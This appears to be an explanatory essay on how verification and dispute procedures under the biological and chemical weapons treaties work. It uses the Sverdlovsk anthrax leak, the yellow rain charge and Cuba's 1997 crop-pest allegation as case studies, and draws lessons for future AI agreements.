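# How accusations under the chemical and biological weapons treaties become propaganda, and what AI agreements can learn from them

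## What a state can do when it suspects a chemical or biological weapons violation

Most of the world's governments have given up germ and poison weapons under two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. The BWC had 184 member states in 2022, and the CWC, in force since 1997, has 193. Under both, a member that suspects another of cheating can formally raise the matter. What happens next depends heavily on the treaty, because only the CWC has a standing organisation with its own inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. BWC members have a small United Nations support office in Geneva, which has no power to inspect.

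Governments have used these procedures in a series of bitter disputes since 1979, and in many of those disputes both the accuser and the accused claimed that events had proved them right. Understanding why matters for any future agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), because its members would need some way to make accusations, answer them and judge them.

### What the treaties ban, and why only one has inspectors

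BWC members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms. Legality depends on purpose, so a vaccine institute may keep anthrax that would be illegal in a weapons programme. The ban on using biological weapons in war comes mainly from an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

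The CWC bans the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and obliges members to destroy any they own. Its ban also depends on purpose, since industry needs many toxic chemicals. But chemical arsenals contain tonnes of agent, stored in shells and tanks that inspectors can count and watch a government destroy, whereas a biological programme can start from a vial and grow what it needs later.

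That technical difference only partly explains why the BWC has no inspectorate. When diplomats negotiated it around 1971, the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its soil, and Western governments, which thought germ weapons had little military value, settled for a ban without inspections. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) traces the BWC's article on resolving problems to a 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed. The negotiators borrowed some of that treaty's phrasing but left out its provisions on verification. By the time negotiators completed the CWC two decades later, at the end of the Cold War, Moscow had dropped its objection to foreign inspectors and signed an agreement with Washington on destroying chemical stocks.

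From the mid-1990s, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have created an organisation with inspectors, but they disagreed over export controls and how far visits to laboratories should go. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and that December the Fifth BWC Review Conference (2001) could agree only to adjourn for eleven months. In 2022 members set up a new working group on strengthening the treaty. The group has to adopt its report by consensus, according to the mandate reproduced in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025), so a single government can hold up the whole package. For now the BWC has no inspectors, and Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy disrupted*, call it "essentially a codified taboo".

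### BWC routes: questions, a meeting, the Security Council

Under Article V of the BWC, members "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" that arise over the treaty's aims or application. They may do so among themselves or through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. The mildest thing a suspicious government can do is ask the other government for an explanation, by sending a diplomatic note or having its ambassador raise the matter in private. Zanders points out that such talks are informal and that neither government has to tell the other members what came of them. In 1991 all members promised a "specific, timely response" to any allegation of a breach, but they set no deadline and appointed nobody to judge whether a response was good enough.

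A government that suspects a violation can ask about the yearly declarations that members of the biological weapons treaty have exchanged since 1987. These now cover research centres, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Members are not legally required to submit them, and 99 of the 184 did so in 2022. No collective body analyses the declarations or checks whether they are true.

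The legal scholar Jozef Goldblat saw the weakness of Article V in 1972. He wrote that direct consultation is "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations" and inoperative between countries at war or otherwise unwilling to cooperate (quoted in Zanders). This is perhaps a little harsh, since friendly governments do misread one another and a private answer can clear up a misunderstanding before it becomes public. But the disputes that become public quarrels are mostly between governments that are at war or unwilling to cooperate.

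A government that gets no satisfactory answer can ask for a formal consultative meeting, which all members may attend. The treaty does not mention such meetings. Members developed the procedure at their review conferences, held about every five years, starting with a loose idea in 1980. In 1986 they recognised each member's right to request a meeting and to request specialised assistance. According to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), a state can ask for that assistance without risking a veto in the Security Council.

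The Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) sets out the timetable, which dates from 1991. The state sends its request to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the depositaries that handle the treaty's formalities. They inform all members immediately and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to settle the arrangements. The formal meeting must take place within 60 days of the request. Holding bilateral talks first is optional.

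The meeting may discuss the problem, suggest ways to clarify it with the help of technical experts, and start other procedures within the United Nations. It has no investigators of its own, so it relies on the evidence the two governments bring and on other members' specialists to assess it. UNIDIR also notes that there is no budget for a meeting, although UN rules require the money in advance, that nobody knows beforehand who will chair it, and that a request for specialised assistance would put members in "uncharted territory". Members have held two of these meetings, in 1997 and 2022.

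In practice, such a meeting decides by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Zanders writes that settling a dispute there takes a conclusion that every participant accepts, including the accuser and the accused. The written rule is less strict. The 1991 text refers to rule 28 of the BWC Review Conference's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, under which a simple majority settles procedural points. On matters of substance, delegates must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president postpones the vote for 48 hours and looks for a compromise. After that, a decision passes if two-thirds of those voting support it and the votes in favour also amount to a majority of all the states taking part.

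Under that proviso, abstentions can defeat a motion. Suppose 90 states attend, 40 vote to declare an accusation unfounded, 5 vote against and 45 abstain. The motion fails because it needed 46 votes, even though nearly nine-tenths of the votes cast were in favour. Governments that only want to stay out of a quarrel between powerful states can therefore prevent a finding by abstaining. Neither of the two meetings went to a vote, so it is hard to say how much of the deadlock comes from the rule and how much from members' reluctance to use it.

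The remaining option under the BWC is to go to the UN Security Council. Under Article VI, any member "which finds that any other State Party is acting in breach" may lodge a complaint there, together with all possible evidence, without first calling a consultative meeting. Members undertake to cooperate with any investigation the Council "may initiate", and the Council is to inform them of the results.

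Zanders points out that this wording is oddly balanced, because the complaining state must already have found a breach while the Council is free to do nothing. A government that only suspects a breach cannot ask for an investigation under Article VI without committing itself to the accusation before anyone independent has looked into it. The government will then find it awkward to back down. The drafters once planned a companion resolution in which the Council would have declared itself ready to act, with no veto, but they dropped it. They also provided no way for a complaint to return to BWC members if the Council fails to deal with it.

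A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution on a matter of substance, even when the complaint is against that member or its ally, but cannot veto one on a procedural matter. Lawyers disagree about which rule covers a decision to set up an investigation. Russia's 2022 complaint, the only one made under Article VI so far, did not settle the question because the proposal fell short of nine votes. At the 1991 conference, members stressed that states should use Article VI in good faith, but they set no penalty for using it in bad faith.

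### Investigations by the UN Secretary-General

Under a standing arrangement separate from both treaties, the UN Secretary-General can also investigate reports of the use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The General Assembly and the Security Council backed this arrangement after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s. In resolution 620 of 1988, the Council encouraged the Secretary-General to promptly investigate allegations from any UN member state, and in 1990 the Assembly endorsed technical guidelines for these investigations.

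The Secretary-General decides whether a report deserves an investigation and chooses experts and laboratories from those that governments have nominated. The team takes samples, examines victims, interviews witnesses and reports its findings. The investigation can start without a vote by any council, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it. This is the closest thing to an inspectorate for biological weapons.

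The Secretary-General's mechanism has severe limits, though. The team needs the consent of the government whose territory it wants to enter, and it must be able to get there. Zanders recalls that UN investigators could not reach the Iraqi town of Halabja after the chemical attack of March 1988 because Iranian forces held it. The mechanism also covers only alleged use, so the Secretary-General has no mandate to send anyone if a government accuses its neighbour of developing a weapon in a laboratory.

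At the Third BWC Review Conference, Chile, Panama, Venezuela and Peru tried to close that gap. They proposed letting any BWC member ask the Secretary-General for a fact-finding inquiry into compliance in general, but the conference's final declaration kept such inquiries to alleged use. Secret programmes, the kind of violation the BWC chiefly addresses, still have no investigator unless the Security Council appoints one.

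### CWC routes: answers on a deadline, and inspectors

All CWC members meet once a year in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties. A 41-member Executive Council runs the organization between sessions. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspicious government also normally starts by asking, but the accused state must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the concern and an explanation of how it does so. The government can also send its question through the Executive Council, which passes it on within 24 hours. The accused state again has 10 days to respond, and the Council forwards the response within 24 hours. If the accuser finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to review the available data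 and write a factual report. The next step is a special session of the Council. If the doubt persists for 60 days, the accuser may seek a special session of the whole Conference, which requires the support of a third of the members.

This procedure is much tighter than BWC Article V, because a state that ignores a question is clearly in default after ten days. But the deadlines can't ensure that the reply is honest or that the questioner accepts it. A government can send nothing but denials on the ninth day, and its accuser can dismiss them as worthless, without either breaking a rule that anyone will enforce at that stage.

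A member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, though no member has ever done so. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

A state that believes it has been attacked with chemical weapons can ask the OPCW for help and for an investigation of alleged use. The Director-General must open the investigation within 24 hours. Inspectors collect soil, fragments, blood and urine, interview survivors and doctors, and send the samples to at least two designated laboratories, national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's tests. They keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each sample from collection to analysis, so that nobody can plausibly claim that someone tampered with it. If the attack took place in a state outside the treaty, or in territory that no member controls,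 the OPCW works with the UN Secretary-General.

The technical assistance visit is the least confrontational of the CWC routes and has proved to be one of the more useful. Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), requires the Technical Secretariat to give members technical assistance and technical evaluation, so a government can invite an OPCW team to its own territory, for example after a suspected poisoning, to take samples or check the results of its own laboratories. The visit needs no vote and no consent from the suspected state. The team reports to the government that invited it, which decides how widely to circulate the findings. The report identifies the chemical but not who was responsible. The drawback is that the accused state has no part in the visit and can complain that its accuser invited the experts, set their task and received their report.

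The OPCW's rules let its members make decisions over objections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference first seeks consensus. If that fails, it waits 24 hours and then decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions are not counted, so a vote of 40 to 5 passes however many other members abstain.

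| Route | Who can start it | Who gathers facts | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral questions (BWC Article V) | Any BWC member | The two governments | Nobody | No decision |
| Formal consultative meeting (BWC Article V) | Any BWC member, through a depositary | Members, with their own experts | Members at the meeting | Consensus in practice; a two-thirds vote is possible on paper |
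| Complaint to the Security Council (BWC Article VI) | Any BWC member | Whomever the Council appoints | Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with a veto on matters of substance |
| Secretary-General's mechanism (alleged use only) | Any UN member | Experts whom the Secretary-General picks | Secretary-General, on whether to investigate | No vote |
| Request for clarification (CWC Article IX) | Any CWC member | The accused state; sometimes an expert group | Executive Council, then the Conference | Two-thirds vote |
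| Challenge inspection (CWC Article IX) | Any CWC member | OPCW inspectors | Executive Council, on the report | Two-thirds vote |
| Investigation of alleged use (CWC) | A CWC member that believes it has been attacked, or one that requests a challenge inspection | OPCW inspectors and designated laboratories | Executive Council, on what to do next | Usually a two-thirds vote |
| Technical assistance visit (CWC Article VIII, 38(e)) | A CWC member, for its own territory | OPCW team and designated laboratories | Nobody; the requesting state receives the report | No vote |

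### Finding out what happened and finding out who did it

An investigation can fully establish that a prohibited act took place (fact-finding) and still leave the political question open, because establishing who carried it out (attribution) is a separate task.

In a hypothetical case, shells land on a market in a border town and thirty people die, many with pinpoint pupils and convulsions. Inspectors arrive five days later and take soil from the craters and blood from survivors. Two laboratories independently find sarin, a nerve agent. The inspectors have completed their fact-finding and done it well, but the government that holds the town blames its neighbour's artillery across the river. The neighbour replies that the town's own garrison staged the attack to win sympathy, or that a militia fired stolen shells.

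The sarin result does not show which of these stories is true. To establish that, investigators would need the angle of the craters, radar tracks, the serial numbers on the fragments, intercepted orders, or impurities in the sarin that match one country's known stock. Much of this evidence is held by the two governments or by intelligence services that would rather not reveal how they got it. CWC inspectors must report any information that might help to identify the weapon's origin, but this duty does not give them a mandate to name the state that used it. The neighbour can therefore accept the whole laboratory report and still deny that it fired.

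Accusations about laboratories are difficult in another way, because the dispute is usually over purpose rather than attribution. If one state accuses another of preparing plague weapons in a research institute, everybody knows whose institute it is, but fermenters, freezers and strains of plague look much the same whether the staff are working on a vaccine or a weapon. A document that shows the institute handling dangerous germs is consistent with both. An investigator would want to know what quantities the institute produced, who paid for the work and what the funders asked for. The BWC has no standing body that can investigate, and the people best placed to explain the work are employees of the accused government, which the accuser already distrusts.

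## Sverdlovsk and yellow rain: two American accusations against the Soviet Union, 1979 to 1994

In the spring of 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. American officials said, correctly, that spores had escaped from a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed bad meat for over a decade. In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of killing guerrillas and villagers in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan with a fungal poison that became known as "yellow rain". Most specialists now think this charge was mistaken, but the United States never withdrew it.

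### The tainted-meat story

News of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. The United States raised it with Moscow in bilateral consultations under Article V of the BWC, a route that UNIDIR says had brought "limited success" by 1986. American officials alleged an accident at a military plant that was mass-producing the anthrax bacterium, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Later in 1980, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published the official reply that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city, and that people had caught it by eating infected meat or touching sick animals.

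The tainted-meat story was plausible. Anthrax had circulated among the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution. During the epidemic, the authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints seized and burned meat coming in from the south. Moscow's refusal to let foreigners investigate looked suspicious, but Moscow refused nearly all foreign inspections.

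Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, asked several times to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1986 Soviet officials instead invited him to Moscow to meet four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak, and in 1988 two of the doctors presented their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and reported 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those in their group who attended thought the visitors had made "a plausible case", but wanted more evidence from autopsies and on where the victims had been.

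From 1990, Russian newspapers undermined the official denial by interviewing Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the meat story. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and now president of Russia, ordered an inquiry in late 1991. In May 1992 a Moscow newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and a few months later the chairman of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament said he doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

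### Plotting the victims against the wind

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. The best substitute was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The researchers checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Other counts are higher. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put the deaths at about 105.

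*New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported pathologists' evidence from the autopsies that the dead had inhaled the spores, which already counted against the explanation that they had eaten contaminated meat. To find the source, the team needed to know where people had been when they inhaled the spores. The place where someone fell ill was a poor guide, because anthrax can take weeks to appear.

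The researchers knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. They placed most workers at their workplaces, put pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home, and put army reservists at the base where they had been taking classes. Fifty-seven of the 66 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from the military microbiology facility, Compound 19, to the edge of the city. Of the other nine, three lived in the strip and three (a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker) had jobs that might have taken them into it.

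The reservists' cases and the wind records dated the exposure to Monday 2 April. Five patients were reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes at Compound 32, an army base just south of Compound 19. The classes began that morning, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April. The team checked wind readings from the city's airport, archived at a research centre in Colorado. In those few days the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and for the rest of the month fewer than 2% of readings had it blowing that way. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 km from the compound.

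Tainted meat cannot produce a pattern like that, because who ate it would not have depended on who was downwind of a laboratory on a particular Monday. The official story was right that livestock had died south of the city, but the same cloud had killed both the animals and the people.

Russian sceptics had objected that a leak should have struck hardest beside the compound. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it drifts, so it gets thinner but covers more people. They calculated that the dose along the centre of the cloud fell 40-fold between 300 metres and 3 km downwind, while the total dose across its width fell only fourfold.

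The study proved a leak and, by implication, a long official lie, but not that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount that does not by itself point to a weapons plant. Officials at the compound had told Russian journalists that they were developing a better vaccine in 1979, and the researchers wrote that they still did not know what work was being done there.

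Most of the evidence on that point came from defectors. Kanatjan Alibekov had been a deputy head of Biopreparat, the civilian part of the Soviet germ weapons programme. He told PBS Frontline that workers at the facility had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Several other senior defectors gave matching accounts of an enormous weapons programme. Western inspectors had still not visited the site when PBS Frontline reported his story.

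### Yellow rain: a charge resting on a few samples

The second accusation began with reports from Hmong refugees. The Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands, had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War. After the communist victory in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese troops set out to crush those who still resisted. Hmong who escaped to Thailand described aircraft that released coloured smoke, powder or, most often, an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs. They said that vomiting, bleeding and death followed. Similar reports came from Cambodia, which Vietnam had invaded, and later from Afghanistan. According to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), a detailed and fairly even-handed history, the reports from Laos alone had described 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths by the end of 1981. Nearly all of these reports came from two camps run by former officers of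 the Hmong army.

American chemists found no known warfare agent in the samples they received, and the symptoms did not match those of any known agent. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in US military medical intelligence, suggested that the cause might be trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins (poisons made by moulds) that can blister the skin and cause vomiting and internal bleeding. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, then tested spotted leaf and stem fragments from an alleged attack in Cambodia. He found three trichothecenes in them and none in a control sample of plants from outside the area.

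On 13 September 1981, about two months after Watson made her suggestion, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence containing "abnormally high levels of three potent mycotoxins". A secret intelligence estimate of February 1982, which Tucker quotes, was more careful about the Soviet role. It conceded that the evidence "does not constitute proof in the scientific sense" but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

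The public version left out that concession. *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (Shultz, 1982), which Haig's successor sent to Congress and to UN members, stated as fact that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and toxin weapons in all three countries. Its new evidence included blood test results and two contaminated Soviet gas masks from Afghanistan.

The laboratory counts, as Shultz and Tucker give them, pointed in different directions.

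| Who tested | What they tested | Positive for trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| Mirocha, by November 1982 | 6 samples from alleged attack sites | 5 |
| Three American university scientists, including Mirocha | Blood, urine or tissue from 33 alleged victims | 16 people |
| A Rutgers University chemist, for ABC News | 1 sample of yellow powder from Laos | 1 |
| US Army laboratory, Maryland | More than 80 samples from alleged attack sites | 0 |
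| Porton Down, the British defence laboratory | About 50 samples from alleged attack sites, 20 of blood and urine | 0 |
| Canadian defence scientists | Blood from 270 Thais who had reported no attack | 5 people |

Laboratories reported toxins in 16 of 33 alleged victims and 5 of 270 other people. The difference is weaker evidence than it first appears, because different laboratories produced the two figures and nobody had checked that the two groups ate the same food. Porton Down also found no toxins in the blood and urine it tested, or in portions of samples in which Mirocha had reported them.

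The handling of the samples was also poor. Refugees collected most of them and passed them to relief workers or officials, so there was no chain of custody. Mirocha had analysed more than 250 control samples, but only a small fraction of the results became public. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that the early detections were probably false positives.

Supporters of the charge answered that most of the samples in the army and British tests had been stored for months before testing. A US Navy researcher, P. J. Hannan, found that trichothecenes can disappear from a leaf's surface in under a week. This is a fair explanation for the negative results, but it makes some of the positive ones harder to explain, since refugees needed about two weeks to walk out of Laos.

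### Experts who could not get in

The Carter administration had wanted an international investigation from the start. It expected a Soviet veto in the Security Council, so it went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The resolution, *Chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1980), passed by 78 votes to 17, with 36 abstentions, and led to a small group of experts under an Egyptian general, Ezmat Ezz. In 1981 none of the countries where the attacks had allegedly happened let the experts in, and they reported that they could not tell whether anyone had used chemical weapons. The Assembly extended their work by 86 votes to 20, with 34 abstentions.

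In 1982, Laos and Afghanistan again refused the experts entry, and Cambodian officials did not offer what the experts considered adequate guarantees of safety. The experts could work only in camps and hospitals in Thailand and Pakistan, where they could interview people and take blood but could not look for shell fragments or choose their own soil and plant samples.

The U.S. Mission to the United Nations cabled the group's conclusions to Washington in its *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982). Most of the alleged victims had reached the experts too late for a medical examination to show anything. Two Hmong refugees said yellow powder had fallen on them only two weeks earlier, but they had a fungal skin infection at least three months old and no trichothecenes in their blood. Another refugee handed over grains that he said soldiers had used to poison food. The grains contained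 carbofuran, a highly toxic chemical, but probably came from an ordinary commercial product. In October the Thai government invited the group to two villages where a yellow substance had appeared in February. Skin complaints had risen markedly in one of them, but by then eight months had passed.

The experts judged the methods in the governments' chemical analyses adequate to identify trichothecenes correctly. Their only reservation was that they could not tell whether the toxins in people's blood came from an attack or from nature. Their final sentence offered some support to both sides, saying that they could not state that the allegations "had been proven" but "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence" that somebody had used some sort of toxic chemical in some instances.

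American delegates complained of "self-defeating standards of evidence" and of the team's unwillingness to enter Cambodia. They let the inquiry lapse, but backed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to list experts and laboratories he could call on at short notice, an early step towards his present investigation mechanism. American conservatives had long distrusted the inquiry. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Poison War* called its pace "lethargic" and pointed to the chairman's role in Egypt's chemical weapons programme in the 1960s, when Egyptian officers worked closely with Soviet advisers.

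Soviet diplomats called the American case a "malicious fabrication". In May 1982 they told the UN that the Americans had stripped Vietnam's forests with herbicides and napalm and then sown elephant grass. Toxic fungi had flourished on the grass, they argued, and the wind had carried the spores to Laos and Cambodia. Western scientists ridiculed this explanation. By offering it, the Soviets also conceded that the toxins were present, which was probably the weakest claim in the American case.

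### Pollen, bees and second interviews

The yellow material contained only traces of the toxins. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put some under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials confirmed the finding, and that November they said the enemy had added the pollen on purpose so that the dried poison would lodge in people's lungs. Watson called it "a very clever, clever mixture".

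Meselson read the transcripts of the briefings and did not believe them. In April 1983 he helped bring officials and academics together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a botanist noticed that the pollen came from local plants that bees visit. Meselson and the botanist telephoned Thomas Seeley, a Yale entomologist who had studied bees in Southeast Asia, and described the spots. Seeley said they sounded like bee faeces.

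The evidence that the yellow spots were bee droppings is strong. Under an electron microscope they looked nearly identical to the droppings of Southeast Asian honeybees. The pollen grains in them were hollow, as they would be after a bee had digested the contents. Adjacent spots on the same leaf held different mixtures of pollen, which fits droppings from different bees much better than poison from a single tank. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee specialist watched swarms in Thailand release showers that covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. The bees flew at about 50 feet and were hard to see. Chinese villagers who reported similar showers in 1976 had also called them yellow rain and been afraid of them.

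Bee droppings do not make people bleed, so the theory also had to explain the sickness. Meselson first suggested mouldy food. Of 26 positive samples from people, 23 dated from the end of the dry season, when villagers were eating old grain. But Kucewicz (1985), in *The ‘Bee Feces’ Theory Undone*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that Meselson had sent 13 samples of Thai food and faeces to laboratories in Canada and Britain and that all were negative. These results weakened the case for natural poisoning, but not the identification of the yellow spots as bee droppings. If the early toxin findings were laboratory errors, there was no poisoning to explain.

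The evidence for the sickness then depended on the refugees' testimony. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist and Meselson's co-author on Sverdlovsk, reviewed the records of 217 interviews, 193 of them with Hmong. Only 8% of those interviewed mentioned bloody vomiting and 10% bloody diarrhoea, and five people described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report. The first American interviewers had asked leading questions and let Hmong leaders in the camps choose the witnesses. Many refugees also hoped that helping the Americans would win them asylum.

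From November 1983 to October 1985, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments questioned some of the refugees again and found little or no confirmation of the alleged attacks. A Hmong resistance leader who had spent eight years around Phu Bia, the mountain where more than 200 attacks had supposedly taken place, told the team that he had never experienced one. Some refugees took back their earlier statements. The administration did not announce any of this. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) made it public, describing the team's work from declassified papers.

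That year the administration repeated the charge in its annual report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations. Haig's officials probably did not invent yellow rain, since the analysts who built the case still defended it two decades later. Repeating the charge after the government's own team had failed to confirm it is harder to excuse. The nearest thing to a retraction came in 1991, when Robert Gates, nominated to head the CIA, admitted at his confirmation hearing that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been "false", but did not elaborate.

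The charge still has defenders, who make some reasonable points. Refugees from widely separated places told similar stories, including the deaths of animals and plants. The reported attacks matched independent intelligence about military operations surprisingly well. And honeybees had been defecating over Southeast Asia for centuries, yet people had reported yellow rain only where a communist army was fighting rebels. Meselson's group replied that reports and samples turned up where American officials were asking for them, and that the reports would have dwindled once the questioning stopped. This seems right about the yellow spots, but it does not rule out that soldiers sometimes used tear gas or another irritant, which would also fit the intelligence about military operations.

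The main later defence of the accusation, Katz and Singer's *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, but that a definitive judgement was impossible. Meselson and Robinson's *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2008) found no sign of anything beyond riot-control agents. Meselson and Robinson's reading is better, because every line of evidence specific to toxins has failed at least one independent check.

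### What a careful reader could have known in 1983

Bowman (1983) gives a good idea of how the two accusations looked at the time. Bowman was an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of both parties in Congress, and he updated his paper on yellow rain that September. He judged the evidence for chemical and toxin weapons "very strong" and wrote that investigators had found nothing to disprove it. He mentioned Sverdlovsk only as a supporting argument that some observers used to show what the Soviet Union was capable of, and he recorded the sceptics' view that natural anthrax might explain it. A reader who relied on his paper would have been more confident in the yellow rain charge, which was mistaken, than in the Sverdlovsk charge, which was true.

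Bowman listed enough reasons to justify doubt: the small number of samples, the missing information about how they had reached the United States, the uncertainty over whether the toxins occurred naturally in the region, and Meselson's new theory about bees. But he did not mention the negative results from the American and British defence laboratories, and the second round of interviews had not begun. On Sverdlovsk, the decisive facts were in KGB files and the notes of local pathologists.

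The behaviour of the accused did not show whether the accusations were true either. The Soviet Union kept investigators out of Sverdlovsk, where it had a great deal to hide, but Laos also kept them out of its highlands, where there was probably no toxin to find. The quality of the denials was misleading in both cases, because Moscow gave a plausible explanation for the accident it had caused and an absurd one for the alleged attacks, for which it had probably not supplied any toxin.

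No procedure available at the time could have resolved this. A complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto, and Bowman noted that this might have seemed to close the matter for good. A single BWC member could not yet call a consultative meeting. Even if one had taken place in 1980, the Soviet delegation could have brought its doctors and their table of 96 cases, and the same presentation impressed well-informed specialists in 1988. A meeting that only heard arguments would probably have made the false denial more convincing. The UN experts had a mandate to investigate alleged chemical attacks, not a laboratory accident, and they had no power to enter any site.

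Finding out where the anthrax came from required little access. Meselson's team needed the names, addresses and workplaces of the dead, a few weeks of conversations with families, and weather records that were already in Colorado. It did no interviews inside Compound 19. An investigator with the same information in the summer of 1979 could have shown that the spores came from the compound, but would have had to get inside to work out what the compound was for.

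The United States could have checked the yellow rain charge with almost no help from Moscow. It had the samples, and most of the witnesses were in Thailand, a friendly country. The State Department could have divided each sample among several laboratories, mixed in unlabelled controls, and had someone with no stake in the answer repeat the interviews, all before Haig went to Berlin.

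## Cuba's 1997 charge that an American aircraft spread a crop pest

In August 1997 BWC members held their first formal consultative meeting at the request of Cuba, which alleged that an American government aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects on the island the previous October. Delegates heard both governments and invited other members to comment in writing. In December the chairman told members that he could not say whether the charge was true.

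### The flight and the infestation

Cuba made its case to the UN Secretary-General in the *Note verbale dated 28 April 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (1997). At 10:08 on 21 October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner over Matanzas province saw a single-engine aircraft about 300 metres above them release a white or greyish mist about seven times. The aircraft was a crop duster that the US State Department used to destroy drug crops, and it had permission to cross Cuba. A Cuban air traffic controller asked the pilot whether he had a technical problem, and the pilot said no.

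Accounts differ on where the aircraft was going. The Cuban note gives the route as Florida to Grand Cayman, but the meeting's chairman spoke of a flight to Colombia, according to Schlein's Voice of America report *Cuba / US Biological* (1997). Both are probably right, since Grand Cayman would be a sensible stop on the way to an anti-drug mission in Colombia.

The first signs of an infestation appeared on 18 December in potatoes on a state farm in Matanzas. In February Cuba's quarantine laboratory identified the insect as *Thrips palmi*, a sap-sucking species from Asia that attacks almost any crop and can carry plant viruses. By June it had infested about 9,000 hectares of fruit and vegetables, according to *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a bulletin from EPPO, a European plant-health organisation. About two-thirds of that area was in neighbouring Havana province.

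### Cuba's causal argument

Cuba argued that the timing and location of the outbreak both pointed to the aircraft. From the number of insects found on 18 December, its pest specialists estimated that the population was three or four generations old. A generation takes 15 to 21 days, so the first insects could have arrived at any time between about 25 September and 3 November. The flight falls within that range, but a range of five and a half weeks is too wide to single out the flight as the source. Cuba dated the arrival to "approximately 21 October", which is more precise than its figures allow.

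The farm planted the potatoes around 10 November, 38 days before the discovery and after the aircraft had passed. Any insects the aircraft dropped would have had to live on weeds or other crops for nearly three weeks. *Thrips palmi* can do that, but if it did, the field where people first noticed the pest may not be where it arrived. Most Cuban specialists had never seen the species, so they could easily have missed earlier colonies.

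Cuba described a zone of highest risk reaching 15 to 20 km west of the air corridor and 20 to 25 km east of it, and said that the real outbreaks matched. But it also counted the whole province as probably exposed, and it gave no wind readings. Wind matters because an insect about a millimetre long falls slowly. If one released at 3,000 metres sank at half a metre a second, it would take 100 minutes to land, and a 20 km/h wind would carry it 33 km. Meselson's team could test its explanation at Sverdlovsk because the wind had blown along the line of victims on only one day, but Cuba's map did not allow that kind of test.

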